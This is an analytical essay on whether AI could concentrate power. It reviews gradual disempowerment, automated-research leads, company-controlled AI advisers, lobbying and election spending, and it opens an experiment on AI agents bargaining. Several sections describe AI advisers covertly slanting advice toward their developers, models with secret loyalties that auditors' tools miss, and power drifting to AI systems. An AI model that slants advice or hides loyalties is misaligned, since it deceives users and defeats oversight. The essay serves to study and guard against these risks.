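Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from governments to the economy and culture. They argue that people influence these systems deliberately, through actions such as voting, boycotts and strikes. People also have influence because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part. They think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

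Private AI wealth could weaken public checks without anyone plotting to take power. A company might replace staff because its competitors do, then use some of the savings to lobby for laws that favour further automation. Politicians might rely on AI systems to draft those laws and explain them. Each change may be an improvement by itself, with cheaper goods and faster public services, while people have less and less say.

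Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable, and may become much richer, but lose their influence. A tenant might get a free apartment, for example, from a landlord who never has to listen to her. In the absolute case, people can no longer secure basic needs such as housing, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

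This argument overlaps with step 4, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that power could pass to the AI systems themselves, in which case the owners would eventually lose it too. A founder who lets AI systems make all his decisions because competitors' systems decide faster than he can may legally own everything but control very little. Evidence that people in general are losing influence would therefore not show that private owners are gaining it.

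### A developer that automates its own research

The third argument applies to very few companies:

1. AI systems become able to do AI research as well as people.
2. Each better system speeds up work on the next.
3. The first developer to reach this point pulls further ahead of its rivals.
4. It turns this lead into an advantage that lasts.

The first three premises do not establish the fourth. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader but stays four months behind. If AI systems double in capability each year, the leader's systems are about 1.26 times as capable as the rival's. If automated research raises progress to a thousandfold a year, the leader's systems are ten times as capable. But once progress slows, the rival reaches the same level four months later and the lead disappears.

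To gain a lasting advantage, the leader must therefore use those months to do something its rivals cannot undo, such as buying up scarce chips or persuading a government to restrict everyone else. 80,000 Hours also describes a leader that simply keeps growing faster than the world economy. A company that started at 1 percent of world output and grew by 30 percent a year, while everything else grew by 3 percent, would need about twenty years to overtake the rest of the world combined. Its rivals, customers and government could react during that time. The company would have to grow far faster to leave them no chance, so this route depends heavily on an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress by AI systems that improve AI.

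Drago and Laine don't rule out an explosion, but they expect slower progress and several competing developers because improvements in robotics and some kinds of research take time in the physical world. 80,000 Hours also accepts that an explosion might not happen or might fizzle quickly.

Hardware suppliers could limit a leading AI developer or protect its lead. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A developer without its own chips cannot pull far ahead if these suppliers refuse to serve it. If they favour it, its rivals may know how to catch up but lack the computing power.

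### Advisers who answer to someone else

The fourth argument concerns people who rent their advice from a company whose interests differ from theirs:

1. People come to rely on AI advisers to understand the world, including politics.
2. A few companies control the most widely used advisers.
3. Those companies could slant the advice in ways that users cannot detect.
4. So they could influence what people believe, including about laws that would restrict the companies.

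80,000 Hours says that an AI adviser might favour its developer without anyone intending it to, because nobody thought carefully about how training had shaped it. Developers also have to choose what a model says about contested subjects, and people who work at an AI company may sincerely find the arguments against regulating that company more convincing.

Even a small effect from AI advice could change the result of a close vote. Suppose 50.5 percent of voters in a city referendum favour restricting landlords' use of AI, and 40 percent of all voters ask an AI adviser about the proposal. If the advice moves 2 in every 100 of those who ask from yes to no, 0.8 percent of all voters switch, support falls to 49.7 percent, and the proposal fails. An effect of this size would not change the result of most votes, and experiments are needed to measure how much AI advisers can change people's minds.

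Users could protect themselves by switching to another adviser, but this may become harder. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun (2026) argues that people can easily leave a chatbot but would struggle to leave a personal agent that knows their preferences and acts through their bank, calendar and email accounts. He adds that Google, Meta and Microsoft have an advantage because they bundle agents with products people already use. He also worries that agents could charge unreasonable commissions, collect data about businesses and harm independent journalism, which is one way the public would learn of slanted advice.

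*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that the availability of a competing product is not a sufficient safeguard. People must in practice be able to understand a decision, negotiate, have the decision reviewed or change provider. For example, a tenant whose agent holds three years of repair requests and correspondence would be foolish to switch in the middle of a dispute if she couldn't take those records with her.

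Competition would also expose some kinds of slant more easily than others. If Google's adviser unfairly praises Google, Microsoft has a good reason to publicise it. But if every AI company wants to avoid the same tax, all their advisers might lean the same way, and a user who compared them would be reassured that they agreed. A better comparison would be an adviser built on an open-weight model and run by a university or a tenants' union, provided it had not been trained using those companies' models.

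### Private owners, developers and governments

These arguments do not apply equally to everyone with money. The property company in the earlier examples can replace its clerks with AI agents, but it cannot train a secretly loyal model or slant the advice millions of people receive.

| Argument | Any rich owner | AI developer | Government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI workers cannot refuse | Within its own business | Yes, and it also shapes what they will refuse | Yes, most seriously in the police and army |
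| Revenue no longer depends on workers | Only if it pays a large share of all tax | Yes, if its industry pays most of the tax | Yes, because its own incentives change |
| Automated research gives a lasting lead | No | Yes | Only if it controls a developer |
| Advisers shape beliefs | Only by influencing a developer | Yes | Only if it can direct or pressure developers |

Control of AI companies matters more here than ownership, so even the richest passive investors would gain leverage mainly through governments' dependence on those companies for revenue. A government that got 40 percent of its revenue from three companies would have to take a threat to relocate very seriously, and the companies' shareholders would benefit even if they had not asked for it.

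Most other billionaires would be in much the same position as everyone else. They might own shares in AI companies and rent the best advisers, but they would still depend on developers who could change the terms. This gives a large group of rich people a selfish reason to oppose extreme concentration.

### The invented case of Apex AI

80,000 Hours combines the arguments in a fictional scenario. In 2029 the American developer Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears losing its lead and puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex holds three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers.

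By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, that would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI systems. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if he blocks it. When citizens ask their own AI advisers, which mostly run on weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models, they hear good arguments for the merger, and the president's proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council openly, but they don't need to, because almost every decision already favors them.

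In this story, the government itself creates the concentrated power, for a reason that most citizens accept. Apex gets its seats without breaking a contract or fighting a court case. The story shows how several weak checks might fail together. Voters could overrule the council if they knew what it was doing, but their advisers belong to the companies the council is supposed to supervise.

The story's least convincing part is how little anyone outside the council does. Courts, Congress and foreign governments hardly appear, and no outside researcher has a model good enough to notice that the council's systems favour Apex. That could happen if Apex were very far ahead, but the story begins with Apex's competitors only a few months behind.

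A scenario like this can show that an outcome is possible, by giving a series of events that might lead to it, but not that the outcome is likely. Each detail makes the story easier to imagine but less probable, since all the details have to come true together. The low probability of this exact story doesn't make concentration unlikely, because power might still end up in a few hands if Apex had two seats instead of three, or if the decisive breakthrough happened in another country.

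Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts rated power centralisation among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, they estimated a greater than 10 percent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took practical measures to reduce the risk.

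This is weaker evidence for step 4 than it seems. Catastrophic harm could mean global democratic collapse, but it could also mean a financial loss of more than $100 billion, less than 0.1 percent of annual world output. An AI company could cause such a loss by overcharging its customers, without weakening any court. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 71 percent likely within five years. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

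### Rivals, states and public resistance

One objection to all four arguments is that rival developers, other industries, foreign governments and most of the rich would obstruct a company that tried to dominate politics. But rivals can have reasons to keep quiet. Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog, warns in The Tribune's *AIs biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power* that AI companies fund, supply and buy from each other, and that people may mistake the success of the most influential ones for infallibility. Amazon, for example, owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, which leaves it badly placed to lead a campaign against the company.

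States can also tax companies, break them up or imprison their executives, and no AI company has an army. Norway, for example, taxes oil profits at 78 percent, and the oil companies pay. These powers are a strong objection to the idea that wealth alone would make governments irrelevant. The objection is weaker if an AI company supplies the government's security systems and advice, as Apex does, because officials may then be unable to use those powers without the company's help. A state strong enough to control the AI companies could itself become the main danger.

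When competitors can copy advanced AI quickly, one person is less likely to keep a lasting advantage over everyone else. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no credible reason to think competitors will stay far behind the capabilities of Claude Mythos, and expects open models to match them eventually. It also raises the concern that, as these capabilities spread, smaller groups will be able to cause serious political disruption.

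Earlier technologies have sometimes concentrated power and sometimes spread it. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was much more plentiful, so rulers came to need large armies of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. AI models seem more like iron as long as open-weight versions stay close to the frontier. But the computing power to run millions of them is still scarce, and AI soldiers would not give ordinary men the bargaining power that iron did.

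In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out organised resistance. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the danger worse, and for expecting societies to slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People form movements and fight over new technologies, and their expectations alone can change what happens. Tenants in Philadelphia, for example, are already campaigning to limit landlords' use of AI.

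Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would weaken resistance. This answer is more convincing for the late stages of the process than the early ones. Workers who begin to lose their jobs can still vote, strike and refuse orders, so the largest conflicts may come while people still have leverage. Jedlička's criticism, that events could branch, reverse or change abruptly, is therefore a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it gives little indication of who would win. A badly managed revolt could give a government an excuse for the surveillance that the protesters feared.

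### Whether centralisation could reduce other dangers

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why it could be right to accept concentrated power in return for safety. A single developer would have no competitors pressing it to skimp on safety tests. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with each other. If only one organisation had the most dangerous capabilities, terrorists could not use them to make biological weapons.

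These benefits would come after the concentration, and the transition could be more dangerous than the present. Companies or countries that believe the winner will rule everyone else have strong reasons to take risks and sabotage each other. A single developer could also make a mistake that no competitor would be able to notice.

Drago and Laine expect a serious AI-enabled catastrophe to produce demands for central control, and they doubt that whoever received emergency powers would give them up. They cite the Soviet Union, where Marxist theory said that a temporary dictatorship would wither away, but Stalin used the state it had built for some of history's most repressive policies. They would rather remove the reason for centralising by making society harder to attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite vulnerable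 software. If such defences worked, letting more people have powerful models would be safer. The defences would not help much against a danger that nobody had foreseen, and some capabilities may be so harmful that restricting them briefly is still better.

### Audits and limits on who gives the orders

Most proposed safeguards try to replace the unplanned checks that large human workforces now provide. Forethought recommends that developers publish rules for how their models should behave, including rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, and that independent groups test whether the models follow them. Outside auditors should examine the models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Security measures should stop unauthorised people, including the company's own senior executives, from changing a model.

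If a company has much better AI than its auditors, it might hide loyalties in its models that the auditors' tools can't detect. This is one reason Forethought and 80,000 Hours both want developers to share their most advanced capabilities with several trusted organisations, such as auditors and Congress, even when releasing them to the public would be unsafe. Audits for hidden loyalties might also reveal that a model has goals nobody intended.

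Limits on who may direct AI systems address the first argument most directly. Suppose three officials decide independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive order. If any one of them can issue it alone, the chance that it is issued is about 27 percent. If all three must agree, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. But requiring all three adds almost no protection if a chief executive or president can dismiss anyone who refuses. For military systems, Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough of them to stage a coup, and that governments buy from several suppliers, though this helps little if all the suppliers build on the same developer's model.

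Whistleblower protection becomes more valuable as workforces shrink. If only five employees know about an illegal plan, and a law raises each one's chance of reporting it from 5 to 20 percent, the chance that at least one does rises from 23 to 67 percent.

Other proposals would protect the users of AI advisers. Von Thun suggests requiring agents to act in their users' interests and to work with competitors' services, so that people can switch without losing everything the agent has stored. The second rule seems easier to enforce, because a regulator can test whether a user's records move to another service but may struggle to prove that an adviser put its owner's interests first. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* notes that the European Union already has several relevant laws on data protection, digital markets and AI, and that the remaining task is to connect them.

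Governments need limits as well, because a rule that takes power from a company often gives it to an official. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a politician. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) observes that states tend to expand their authority in emergencies. It proposes that emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a fixed period unless someone renews them, that governments report publicly on how they use AI, and that independent boards be able to revoke permission.

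People in power can repeal or ignore any of these rules. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to help, because some cannot be removed without another institution's consent, and because many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose. There is a good case for adopting these safeguards early, while politicians and executives do not know which of them would benefit from having no such rules.

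## What paid lawyers, advisers and lobbyists have bought

Rich people and large companies have long been able to buy better lawyers, investment managers and lobbyists than everyone else. Those experts' results are the best evidence from before AI on step 2 of the claim, that better advice wins more contests. The evidence is hard to interpret because clients choose their advisers. A client who can afford the best lawyer in the city usually has other advantages too, so her wins do not show how much the lawyer added.

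### Litigants who keep coming back

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that courts favour "repeat players", who bring or defend many similar cases, over "one-shotters", who rarely go to court. A landlord with several thousand apartments is a repeat player, and a tenant facing her first eviction is a one-shotter. Galanter explains in *Afterword* that he wanted to start from the parties to a lawsuit rather than from legal rules.

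A corporate landlord wrote the lease before there was a dispute, knows the court clerks, and can withstand losing a case now and then. It can settle cases that might set a precedent against it and fight those that might set one in its favor, while the tenant only wants to keep her home. Hardly any of these advantages depend on having a better lawyer. *Do the “Haves” Still Come Out Ahead?* (2024) calls Galanter's explanation of why the "haves" win essentially structural, because it concerns how the legal system's basic design limits its use for redistribution.

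Later researchers tested the idea by counting wins. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024) summarises earlier findings that governments have generally done better in court than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues (1987) examined a century of decisions by sixteen state supreme courts and found that the stronger party had an average advantage of only about 5 percentage points. In the federal courts of appeals between 1925 and 1988, however, well-organised repeat players were much more likely to win than one-shotters with fewer resources.

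The main weakness of all these counts is that rich litigants may bring stronger cases. Suppose two landlords use the same lawyer, and each could sue to evict 100 tenants, of whom 60 have no real defence and 40 have a good one. The lawyer wins 90 percent of the easy cases and 25 percent of the hard ones. A landlord that files all 100 cases wins 64 percent, while one that files only the easy cases wins 90 percent. Anyone comparing their win rates would think the second landlord had a much better lawyer. The bias can also go the other way, since defendants with weak cases may spend the most on lawyers and still lose.

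Win rates also don't measure most of the effects of wealth. *A Classic at 25* argues that success in court has relatively little to do with the power of the "haves" or with why they do so well in life. For example, a landlord can lawfully raise the rent until a tenant leaves, without going to court.

### Philadelphia's murder cases

When a court assigns lawyers at random, it removes the bias that arises when clients choose their lawyers and lawyers choose their cases. Each type of lawyer gets about the same mix of strong and weak cases, so a large difference in results must come from the lawyers.

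Philadelphia unintentionally came close to assigning defense lawyers at random. From April 1993, every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer went to the city's public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rule to study 3,157 people charged with murder between 1994 and 2005. Compared with the appointed lawyers, the public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19 percent, the chance of a life sentence by 62 percent and expected time in prison by 24 percent. They did not change the total number of charges on which defendants were found guilty.

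Some defendants changed lawyers, often because the public defenders had a conflict of interest. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by whether they were initially assigned a public defender, and scaled up the difference to account for those who switched. For example, if 80 of every 100 defendants kept their public defender and all 100 together had 8 fewer convictions, the effect on those 80 would be 10 percentage points. When Anderson and Heaton applied the methods of earlier studies to the same cases, they found far smaller effects, because the way defendants had ended up with their lawyers hid much of the benefit.

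The prison estimates are less certain than the conviction results because they rely on how long earlier prisoners served. Anderson had also worked for the public defenders' organisation, in a different unit, from 1996 to 2004. The most important limitation for step 2 is that the study compares lawyers with different resources and pay. The public defenders worked in salaried teams of two, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses. An appointed lawyer got a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. Lawyers in comparable federal murder cases worked a median of 436 hours. An appointed lawyer who did the same would have earned about $4.60 an hour for preparation.

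This is strong evidence that adequate help is worth far more than inadequate help, which supports the equalising hypothesis at least as well as it supports step 2. David Abrams and Albert Yoon (2007) came closer to comparing good lawyers with better ones by studying felony cases that a public defender's office in Las Vegas had randomly assigned to its own lawyers. Clients of lawyers with ten years' experience spent 17 percent less time in prison than clients of first-year lawyers. So skill still made a difference among lawyers with the same employer and resources. Nobody has run a similar test on the most expensive law firms, whose clients would be unlikely to agree to random assignment.

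### Investment returns on large fortunes

*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Andreas Fagereng and colleagues, 2020) used twelve years of tax records for the whole Norwegian population. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned an annual return on their net worth 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th percentile, or 10 points higher after tax. Much of this gap reflects debt, because people with few assets can easily pay more in interest than their assets earn.

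The gap within the upper half of the distribution is more relevant. Davide Malacrino, one of the co-authors, calculated in a summary for the International Monetary Fund that a dollar invested in 2004 would have grown to $1.50 by the end of 2015 at the returns of someone at the 75th percentile, and to $2.40 at the returns of someone in the top 0.1 percent. The difference of a little over 4 percentage points a year makes a large difference to the compounding that step 3 requires.

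Tax records do not show who had a good adviser, so it is unclear how much of the difference in returns comes from advice. Rich people take more risk, and many own private companies, so part of their return may be payment for their own work. But returns differed even within narrow types of asset, and the same people tended to do well year after year. Fagereng and colleagues attribute this persistence partly to risk and the size of people's holdings, and partly to financial knowledge and entrepreneurial talent.

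University endowments are a clearer comparison, because universities hire people to invest their money and do not get rich by founding companies. Thomas Piketty compared the returns, after inflation and management costs, of about 850 American endowments between 1980 and 2010. Endowments below $100 million averaged 6.2 percent a year, those above $1 billion averaged 8.8 percent, and those of Harvard, Yale and Princeton averaged 10.2 percent.

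Piketty reports that Harvard spent nearly $100 million a year managing its endowment, only about 0.3 percent of the endowment's value. At the same rate, a college with a $50 million endowment would spend $150,000, barely enough for one good analyst. Large endowments used their experts to invest in private companies, property and other assets that small colleges could not easily assess.

The best results come from three universities in one exceptional period, which weakens this evidence. Those universities invested early in private equity, and others have since copied them. In the 2023 and 2024 financial years, the smallest endowments outperformed the largest, mainly because the smaller ones held more listed shares during a boom. An adviser's edge can therefore last for decades without being permanent.

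Rich clients also pay advisers to reduce their taxes, sometimes illegally. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman matched names on leaked customer lists from HSBC's Swiss private bank and the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca to official wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. They estimated that the richest 0.01 percent of households evaded about 25 percent of the taxes they owed, while random audits detected less than 5 percent evasion at every level of wealth.

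The 25 percent figure depends on how much money Scandinavians hold offshore in total and on whether the leaked clients are typical, and neither is known precisely. The pattern is more certain than the figure. Alstadsæter and colleagues suggest that it arises because each extra client makes exposure more likely, so a banker who sells secrecy does best by serving a few very rich people.

### Lobbying and whose preferences become law

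In 2004 Congress let American multinationals bring home foreign profits at an effective tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) estimated that the 93 companies that lobbied for the law spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion, a return of more than $220 for every dollar.

The 220-to-1 return can't be generalized to all lobbying, because Alexander and colleagues studied a campaign that succeeded. If the lobbying raised the law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, the expected return was about $11 per dollar, which is still excellent. Companies that had not lobbied could also claim the tax break. Some companies would have left their profits abroad without it, so part of their calculated saving is tax they would not have paid anyway.

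For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about proposed policy changes, and checked whether each change happened within four years. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when one in five people at the 90th income percentile supported it, and 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of people with middle incomes had almost no effect.

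Critics accept the data but dispute the conclusion. Omar Bashir (2015) showed with simulations that the statistical test could miss much of any influence average citizens had, partly because their views are so similar to those of the affluent. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found only 185 cases in which majorities of the two groups disagreed, and the affluent got their way in 53 percent of them. Gilens has replied that this count leaves out how strongly each group felt. Peter Enns (2015) adds that ordinary people may get the policies they want simply because richer people want them too.

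The rebuttals seriously weaken the idea that American policy ignores the middle class. They provide little evidence about the owners of AI companies, because people at the 90th income percentile are mostly doctors, managers and other well-paid professionals. No opinion survey includes enough billionaires to measure what they want.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

AI companies must report their federal lobbying, but the totals also cover subjects other than AI, such as child safety and antitrust. The 2025 figures below come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, except Anthropic's, which comes from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. The 2026 figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One is an advocacy group that campaigns against the influence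 of money in politics.

| Company | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $26.29 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $16.62 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |

The specialist AI developers spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies but are catching up. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic reported $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Nvidia's figures are not strictly comparable because it uses a different accounting method, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby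 en Washington* (2026). Across all industries, Bloomberg Government counted almost $130 million in payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025.

These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 2 percent of what each of its founders made by selling shares in its IPO. It would be strange for the company to stop there if every dollar of lobbying really returned $220. More likely, the first few lobbyists produce most of the benefit, or lobbying can't get companies what they most want from government, however much they spend.

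The companies' lobbying aims differ. Anthropic's lobbying subjects include chip export controls, AI provisions in a child safety bill and who pays for data centres' electricity, according to Infobae. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors share information. The biggest dispute is over whether states may regulate AI. OpenAI wants only federal rules, whereas Anthropic has supported stricter state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed': AI giants are funding ad wars* (2026).

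### State laws and the fight to override them

Industry has so far failed to get Congress to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal state laws, though Issue One describes the order as imposing a moratorium.

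Industry has had more success weakening state bills than killing them. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. A year later he signed a narrower Wiener bill, which Anthropic had endorsed, requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act went further. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) explains that the bill would have required safety plans and incident reports and prohibited the release of "high-risk models". While it was waiting for the governor's signature, a group funded by AI investors launched a multimillion-dollar campaign against its sponsor, Alex Bores. The governor signed it in December 2025, after negotiations that reduced the fines and brought it closer to California's law. The campaign did not stop the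 law, and it is impossible to know how much of the weakening was due to the campaign, since governors have their own reasons to avoid frightening employers.

Lobbying has had mixed results at the federal level too. In *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's summary of Financial Times reporting, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute says the industry resoundingly lost the fight over state laws but otherwise had a good quarter, because very little regulation changed. She credits lobbying with the government's preference for informal signals over enforceable rules. Yet Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, and the government still used export controls in June to stop the release of the company's Fable model.

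Some of the most valuable access does not appear in lobbying totals. Issue One reports that the White House appointed Mark Zuckerberg to its AI advisory council, alongside Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen. Nobody has to disclose a price for a seat on the council, which may be worth more than another ten lobbyists.

### The November 2026 elections

Two opposing networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections, focused on AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which favours stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

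Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred Public First from using an earlier $20 million donation to influence federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). The donation may still have helped the group indirectly, by paying for public education that the group would otherwise have had to fund itself and by making the group look like a serious rival to Leading the Future.

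The results, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives them, seem at first to favour the industry's network:

| Network | Spent | Candidates elected to Congress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

But these win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

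Money probably matters most in primaries, where few people vote and many of them know little about the candidates. In a Republican primary in Montana, a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on advertisements for Al Olszewski's opponent. Olszewski lost by 30 points and told the Los Angeles Times that he could not compete with that kind of money. But in the most famous primary, Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million against him.

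That victory also hurt the winners' fundraising. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees. The network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, also said he would not give again. In Brockman's case, the staff of an AI company limited how one of its owners used his money, a check that AI systems would not provide if they replaced those employees.

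In the general election, large donors did badly where voters were already angry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that super PACs close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. The network also backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Elon Musk, the largest donor, spent more than $445 million on the whole election, including $205 million on a Texas Senate race that his candidate lost, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. These defeats do not prove that the money had no effect, because the president's party usually loses seats at midterms and voters were also unhappy about prices and a war.

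Public First has spent money in support of regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's, both won seats in the House of Representatives with Public First's help. But if rich AI companies and investors fund both sides, voters may still have a narrower choice than they would have had otherwise. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI.

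Donors cannot be sure of getting what they paid for even when their candidate wins. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Donors may get more from legislators who do nothing. A federal law has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, so a well-funded opponent needs far fewer allies to block a bill than a supporter needs to pass it.

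The very rich may get the most for their money when they pay to block a tax. Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on billionaires' wealth. Its opponents, including Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, raised more than $375 million and outspent its supporters by 250 to 1, The Straits Times reports. On election night it appeared likely to fail. Someone with $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, about thirteen times what all the opponents raised. The measure might have failed without their money, but paying for the campaign made financial sense even if it only slightly raised the chance of defeating the tax.

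### What changes when anyone can copy the expert

These records support the part of step 2 about quality. Better-resourced lawyers kept murder defendants out of prison, and large endowments earned more than small ones for thirty years. There is no obvious reason good advice should be worth less when it comes from an AI system. There is much less evidence on the very best advice, and in politics it is hard to separate the effect of advice from the effect of the money spent alongside it.

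Skilled AI work may not be scarce in the way skilled legal work is. A brilliant litigator can take only a few big cases a year, and professional rules stop her from representing both sides of a case. A developer can run the same model for a landlord and a tenant on the same afternoon. In Philadelphia, a few appointed lawyers took on more murder cases than they could properly prepare. At the illustrative price of $6.25 an hour used earlier, 436 hours of an AI agent's work would cost $2,725, not much more than the flat fee those lawyers received. An agent could read every page of the case file, though it couldn't go out and find a reluctant witness.

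But much of what rich clients buy is scarce for reasons other than a shortage of expert knowledge, so the best opportunities could stay in few hands even if that knowledge became almost free. A landlord that writes the lease keeps that advantage even if its tenants have equally good advisers. Galanter thought one-shotters would gain most by organising into groups that could act as repeat players, and Krier hopes AI agents will organise the factory's neighbours in the same way. An investment fund can accept only so much money before its opportunities run out, and a tax scheme that an AI adviser explained to everyone would soon attract legislators' attention.

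Political access is even harder to copy. According to Issue One, six large technology and AI companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, to influence a Congress of 535 members. A tenants' union could use an AI agent to write a briefing as good as any from those lobbyists, but a senator would still have limited time for meetings and might reserve it for people who could help fund her next campaign.

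## Experiments in which stronger and weaker AI agents bargain

Researchers who study AI agents can assign advisers to clients instead of letting clients choose. They can give the same person a strong agent in one market and a weak agent in another, and compare the results. This is the most direct test of step 2, that better advice wins more contests. It also involves the competition between agents that Sharp and colleagues expect to produce new inequalities.

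In most of these experiments, the stronger agent got the better price. But the size of the advantage varied widely, and a model's general ability did not always predict how well it bargained.

### Four copies of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods that the company set up in December 2025 among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. AI agents did all the buying and selling. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong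 balls.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time and told participants only at the end which one was real. In two copies, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know that the models differed. Because the models were assigned at random, people with better things to sell were no more likely to get the better agent.

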